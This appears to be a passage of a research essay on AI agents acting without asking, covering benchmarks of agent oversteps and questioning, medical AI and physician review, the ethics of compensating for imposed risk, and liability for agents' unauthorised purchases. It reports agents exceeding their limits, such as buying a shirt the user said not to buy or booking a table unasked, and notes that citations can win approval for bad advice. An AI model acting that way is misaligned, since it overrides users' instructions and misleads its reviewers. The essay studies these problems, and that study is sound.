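The researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. But they counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, and the tasks were short. Longer tasks could give agents more opportunities to go wrong.

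Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in about 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may have helped, or agents that ask may be more careful in other ways. Even if asking explains the whole difference, making every agent ask would reduce the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%, leaving nearly three quarters of the oversteps.

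The simulated user never agreed to an action that went too far, so in the 14.0% of runs where agents asked but still overstepped, the agents must have asked about something else, asked too late or ignored the answer. Asking would probably protect real people less, because they sometimes approve such actions without thinking.

### Asking too little and too much

HiL-Bench measures whether agents ask the right questions. Each task is missing three to five pieces of information that the agent can't get by searching or guessing. If the agent asks a relevant question, it receives the missing information. These are the results for the database tasks, where each model had three attempts.

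| Model | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

Trinh and colleagues reported in April 2026 that AI models could do the work when they had the information, but often guessed instead of asking for it. The models did even worse on the programming tasks, where none solved more than about a tenth of the tasks when it had to ask. Developers have released stronger models since.

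Their scoring also penalises asking too much, because it combines the share of gaps an agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that asked 50 questions to cover 80% of the gaps, with only 8% of those questions relevant, would score 14.5 out of 100. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. This helped it solve more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and programming work.

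Simply requiring an agent to ask questions doesn't seem to help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in each of 370 test runs. The agent took more steps but didn't clearly complete more tasks of any type. In the largest group of runs, the average number of steps rose from 37 to 50, while the completion score fell from 0.58 to 0.55, a drop that could be due to chance.

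Completion scores can also be misleading. In one PersonaCUABench task, a user careful about money asked for a fixed price before the agent sent someone an offer of work. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the automatic scoring gave it zero for leaving the task unfinished. Training agents on scores like these would teach them to ignore such requests.

An agent can be more selective about its questions when it knows how busy the user is. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was available for questions, and in others that she was very busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. The busier they said the user was, the more each question improved the agent's work.

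Agents also have to decide when to give up and hand a task back. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests this by putting faults in the way of coding agents. An agent fails if it keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it can't get past the fault, or if it hands back a problem it could still have solved.

### When the agent judges better than its reviewer

Much of the case for human review assumes that the reviewer knows better than the agent, which is no longer a safe assumption in some areas of medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). On very hard cases, the system made the right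 diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. Specialists might also have done better than generalists on the very hard cases.

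Replacing all the system's diagnoses with the physicians' would make things worse, but a reviewer can change only the ones she thinks are wrong. In 100 very hard cases, the system is wrong about 17 times. A doctor who corrected half of those errors would add about 8.5 right diagnoses. She would lose that gain if she also overruled the system in slightly more than 10% of the 83 cases it got right. So she has to be good at spotting the system's errors in cases she would mostly get wrong on her own.

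Doctors are imperfect at telling good AI advice from bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians accepted the AI's correction 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted its bad advice 65% of the time when they were right.

Citations made the physicians more likely to trust advice, whether or not it was right. They accepted 77% of correct advice with a supporting citation and 34% without one. They resisted 92% of wrong advice without a citation, but only 35% with one. An agent could therefore get approval for a bad recommendation more easily by adding a citation.

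*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors without it, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. How the doctor and the AI work together may matter as much as how good each is.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two arrangements across ten datasets. In the first, people give their own answer, see the AI's and decide whether to change theirs. They reject 80% of incorrect advice that contradicts them, but they are also unlikely to change their answer when the AI is right. In the second, a person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, another person settles the disagreement independently. This second person rejects only 47% of the AI's wrong answers. The second arrangement is still more accurate overall, because the AI is right 77% of the time and the second person confirms more of its correct answers.

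A tiebreaker doesn't always improve on the AI alone, however. Suppose the AI is right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no decision, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Involving people then improves accuracy only if each person is right more than about 65% of the time. Accuracy rises to 81% if each is right 70% of the time, but falls to 73% if each is right only 60% of the time.

Reviewers can still catch some errors. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a doctor who rejected an AI's advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it. Without AI help, the study's nine primary care physicians followed only about half of the guideline recommendations. Most of their errors were omissions of tests, treatments and safety checks, and they seldom proposed anything unsafe. Doctors like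 these might reject an agent's bad suggestion but fail to notice that it had left out a good one, such as the third drug that would have been better for the clinic's patients.

A doctor's approval can catch a wrong diagnosis, while a patient's approval shows which risks she is willing to take. Microsoft's system may be much better than her doctor at diagnosing her, but the diagnosis doesn't reveal whether she would accept a 1% chance of a bleed for a 6% chance of avoiding a stroke. As agents become better at medicine, having a generalist check the diagnosis will add less, but asking the patient how she feels about a bleed will remain useful, provided that she understands the question and the agent acts on her answer.

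## Whether compensation makes the risk acceptable

A patient can understand the figures, agree to the new drug and still be one of the 10 who bleed. Suppose the clinic promises beforehand to compensate anyone who bleeds. That promise might make an otherwise wrongful risk permissible, or it might affect only what the clinic owes after someone is injured.

### The cabin in the blizzard

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a backpacker whose life is threatened by a sudden blizzard. He finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, and spends three days eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the backpacker is surely justified, and that almost everyone would agree he owes the owner for the damage.

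Feinberg uses a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson to explain how the backpacker can owe compensation without having done wrong. Someone infringes a right by acting against it, and violates it only if acting that way is also wrong. The backpacker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. Feinberg rejects the alternative view that the right never covered emergencies, because the owner might then deserve sympathy or charity, but nobody would owe him compensation.

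Owing compensation doesn't show that an action was wrong. Paying it settles a debt but doesn't seem to make the action right. A backpacker caught in a blizzard could break into a cabin to save his life even if he were penniless, because the blizzard justifies the break-in. If he broke in to enjoy the view, he would act wrongly even if he left a generous cheque.

In the burst-pipe case, unlike in the backpacker case, the owner reimburses the neighbour, because she acts for his benefit. An agent that switches its own patients' drug resembles the neighbour, because each patient stands to gain. If it uses up the neighbouring clinic's medicine, it is more like the backpacker, and that clinic's patients have a stronger claim to compensation.

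### What passengers owe Jeb

Contractualists disagree about how far compensation can make it acceptable to impose a risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses his left arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury.

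On the ex post view, which is based on how people end up, Jeb's lost arm outweighs any one passenger's convenience, so air travel is wrong if he gets no compensation. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, guaranteeing him that sum makes air travel permissible.

On the ex ante view, which is based on people's prospects beforehand, flying is permissible even without the guarantee, because a one-in-a-million risk is a small burden. It is then hard to see why Jeb is owed anything, since he had the same good odds as everyone else under the flight path and was unlucky.

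The best ex ante reply, which Endörfer draws from Rahul Kumar and Yunmeng Cai, is that the policy should include compensation from the start. Jeb's prospects are better if passengers promise to pay for injuries. If they can do so without much trouble, he can reasonably reject a policy that doesn't include that promise.

Endörfer answers that the reply justifies paying everyone a little in advance, not compensating the person who is injured. A one-in-a-million chance of receiving $500,000 is worth 50 cents on average, so passengers could give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and leave Jeb to cope with his injury. If they offered a dollar, a risk-neutral person would prefer it to the chance of $500,000. Endörfer considers it callous to tell Jeb that his dollar settles the matter, and calls this the callousness objection.

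Suppose a cautious person under the flight paths squares her chance of escaping injury, as in Buchak's working example. She then roughly doubles the weight of a tiny risk, so anything over about a dollar would still satisfy her. Endörfer allows that others might want far more, perhaps $10,000, and still thinks each passenger's share of the cost could be small. But if 100 million passengers shared the bill, paying everyone under the flight paths $10,000 in advance would cost each passenger $1,000, while paying about ten injured people $500,000 each would cost a passenger five cents. A passenger could reasonably object to the larger bill. The ex ante reply therefore succeeds only if people under the flight paths are extremely cautious.

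Defenders of the ex ante view can also say that passengers must help Jeb once he is hurt, whatever they paid him earlier. Endörfer thinks this reply faces a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, the ex ante view is still callous. If the help is worth as much as $500,000, the ex post view would permit flying too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less.

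I don't think the second half of the dilemma succeeds. The ex ante view would still be more permissive about injuries that no payment can repair. Its defenders can also treat the refusal to help Jeb as a new act, as Frick does with experimenting on someone whose name came up in a lottery. By then, Jeb's loss is certain and each passenger's share of the cost is a few cents. The refusal would be easier to defend if Jeb had sold his claim for a dollar, but he never did.

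### A fund for vaccine injuries

The United States already pays large sums to the few people injured by vaccination, which benefits the wider public. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that Congress created the programme in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. Injured people can claim compensation without proving fault. In return, they must generally use the programme before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000, and anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue over that injury.

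The programme covers 16 vaccines. An official table lists the known injuries for each vaccine and how soon they appear, and a claimant whose case matches the table doesn't have to prove the cause. Anyone else must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, which requires a medical theory connecting the two, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. If someone dies, their estate receives $250,000. The money comes from a 75-cent tax on each dose. Many people contribute a little and the few who are injured receive a lot, which is the opposite of giving everyone under a flight path 50 cents.

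HRSA, the federal health agency that helps run the programme, gives totals up to 1 August 2026 in *Data & Statistics* (2026). People had filed about 30,000 claims since 1988. The programme had found 13,310 eligible for compensation and dismissed 13,360. It had paid claimants about $5.0 billion, an average of roughly $378,000 per award, and lawyers another $650 million. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses between 2006 and 2024, and 11,050 claims from that period led to awards. That is nearly two awards per million doses, although the agency's summary gives the rate as about one.

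About 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme therefore probably pays some people whose injuries weren't caused by a vaccine. That seems reasonable, because it spares the others from having to prove something they may be unable to prove. A patient who bled while taking the clinic's new drug would have similar trouble proving that she wouldn't have bled without it.

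Claims still take two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters to decide them, and the Congressional Research Service reports that more than 3,400 claims were pending in September 2025.

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme for emergency medical products, which has paid far fewer people. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the programme had decided 8,004 claims by June 2026, found 149 eligible and paid 90. The two programmes receive different claims, so these figures don't show how many deserving people went unpaid. But if compensation is what justifies putting someone at risk, she has to be able to collect it if she is harmed.

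A duty to pay can also discourage a beneficial action. If the clinic had to pay $250,000 for each bleed but nothing for strokes it failed to prevent, switching 1,000 patients would cost it $2.5 million, while leaving them on the old drug would cost it nothing. A shared fund like the one for vaccines would remove that reason not to switch. But it would also give the clinic less reason to look for a safer drug, unless the clinic's contribution rose with the number of injuries.

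### Losses that money cannot repair

The $250,000 for a death goes to the estate, so the person who died gets nothing from it. Feinberg discusses an even harder case from Thomson, in which an aggressor ties a child to the front of his tank and you can survive only by blowing it up. Feinberg thinks you are presumably justified in doing so. No payment would restore what the child's parents had lost, but he thinks you would then have a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow" with them.

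Endörfer accepts that the ex post view becomes strict again when an injury cannot be compensated. The view may still permit a practice that prevents more deaths than it causes. For example, ambulances may speed to emergencies even if they occasionally kill a pedestrian, but they may not run red lights to deliver cold medicine.

Many losses from AI agents are relatively small but still hard to undo. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, points out that a shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. If an agent sends a user's medical results to her employer, compensation might help her find another job, but it wouldn't make the results private again.

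### Who pays for the agent's mistake

A user can lose money even on a purchase that is easy to refund. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from her account, the developer has a record of her instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she set. The retailer may have relied on access to her account that she approved weeks earlier.

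Banks generally treat an unwanted purchase by an AI agent as the user's responsibility because the user authorised the agent to act, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). The article compares this authorisation to handing someone a credit card. It names American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI, and suggests giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance.

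Under ordinary agency law, if a human assistant appears to have authority and buys the wrong thing, the seller can often hold the employer to the sale. The employer can then seek to recover the loss from the assistant, who disobeyed instructions. An AI agent, by contrast, has no money, so the user would have to claim against its developer, and her contract with the developer may limit what she can recover.

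The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals mainly with the sale and can bind a user to her agent's contract. It lets people undo some mistakes they make with a seller's automated system, but doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent made the mistake.

Compensation is even harder to get when an agent sends a message or deletes a file, because there may be no charge to dispute. Vogel describes an investor whose assistant, Instinct, sent an email without consulting her. Another investor asked the same assistant to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. He at least knows how much he lost. Someone whose agent deletes family photographs would have to show what they were worth, as well as why the developer should pay.

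California no longer lets companies escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but an injured person still needs a legal claim. Vogel wants companies to decide, before releasing an assistant, who will investigate its unauthorised actions and how they will fully compensate users for their losses.

### What Google's payment protocol records

Better records would settle some of these disputes. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as a common way for agents, shops and payment companies to prove what a user authorised. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

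AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed permissions, called mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment. If the user is present, she sees the exact basket and signs for it on a screen that no language model controls. If she is away, she signs limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase. The shop and the payment companies then use ordinary software to check that the purchase falls within her limits. Each mandate carries a digital fingerprint of the shop's basket, so nobody can later swap in a different one. The shop and payment processor return receipts.

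In the shirt example, the user never agreed to a purchase, so the agent should have no mandate to show. A shop that follows the protocol would refuse the sale. The protection fails if the agent can still buy through an ordinary shop account with a saved card.

An earlier version of AP2 considers a case where an agent chooses blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the basket, her signature is evidence against her. If the agent bought the shoes while she was away, comparing the purchase with her signed instructions should reveal the mistake. The document says that the user, the shop or the card issuer should usually be responsible, and the agent only if it got a crucial decision wrong. But it leaves each payment network to set its own liability rules, and the later version excludes the details of resolving disputes from its scope.

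AP2 can therefore prove that an agent exceeded a $1,000 limit, but not who must return the money or whether the user understood what she signed. It also doesn't cover emails or deleted files. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require some agents to record their actions as they happen. But Fortune notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the final outcome across every company involved.

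### Paying for more autonomy

Suppose a developer promised to refund any loss from an unapproved purchase, promptly and without requiring the user to prove fault. Could its agent then reasonably act more often without asking?

When the agent was 90% sure of an action that could gain the user 10 or lose them 50, acting without asking was worth 4 to the user on average. If the developer refunds the whole loss, acting is worth 9 to the user, but the developer pays 5 on average, so the total is still 4. The refund moves the loss to the company that can improve the agent.

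A user has good reason to let an agent make small financial decisions if its developer guarantees to cover the losses. She might let the agent renew her home insurance while she is on a flight, knowing the developer will cover any cancellation fee. If the guarantee is reliable, she risks little more than inconvenience. I think this justifies wider autonomy, provided she has agreed to it and the losses fall on her and are easy to measure and repay. It wouldn't justify letting the agent send her private messages or gamble with a neighbour's money.

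The terms of the refund also affect how the agent behaves. If the developer pays for mistakes but the user spends her own time answering questions, the developer has a reason to have the agent ask too often. That reason is stronger if her approval cancels the refund, because the developer could then avoid paying by getting her to click "yes" to everything. A better guarantee would still cover a mistake she had approved if the agent described the action misleadingly or buried the request among dozens of routine ones.

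### Buying permission to impose risk

The main objection is that compensation would let a developer treat harm as a business expense. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's worry that compensation could become "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

Developers may also pay too little compensation. Suppose a new feature gives each user a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of $1, and earns the developer 50 cents per user. If the developer had to repay every loss, it would drop the feature. If only a quarter of the victims claimed, refunds would cost 25 cents per user and the feature would be profitable, even though users lost more than the developer earned. Many victims may not claim because they don't know what happened. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, half of which took 70 days or more to come to light.

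A developer could correct for this by looking for losses itself and paying without waiting for a claim, and a regulator could fine the developer for the losses it missed. But even repaying every loss in full wouldn't answer the whole objection. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people aim a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as they fully compensate anyone they hit. The rule is plainly unacceptable, and contractualists can explain why without appealing to the injuries, since people also have reason to object to conduct that threatens their control over their own lives.

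An unwanted shirt is trivial by comparison, but the user had told the agent not to buy it. A guaranteed refund can give her a reason to allow the agent more freedom, but it doesn't entitle the developer to assume she has, let alone to overrule her when she has said no.
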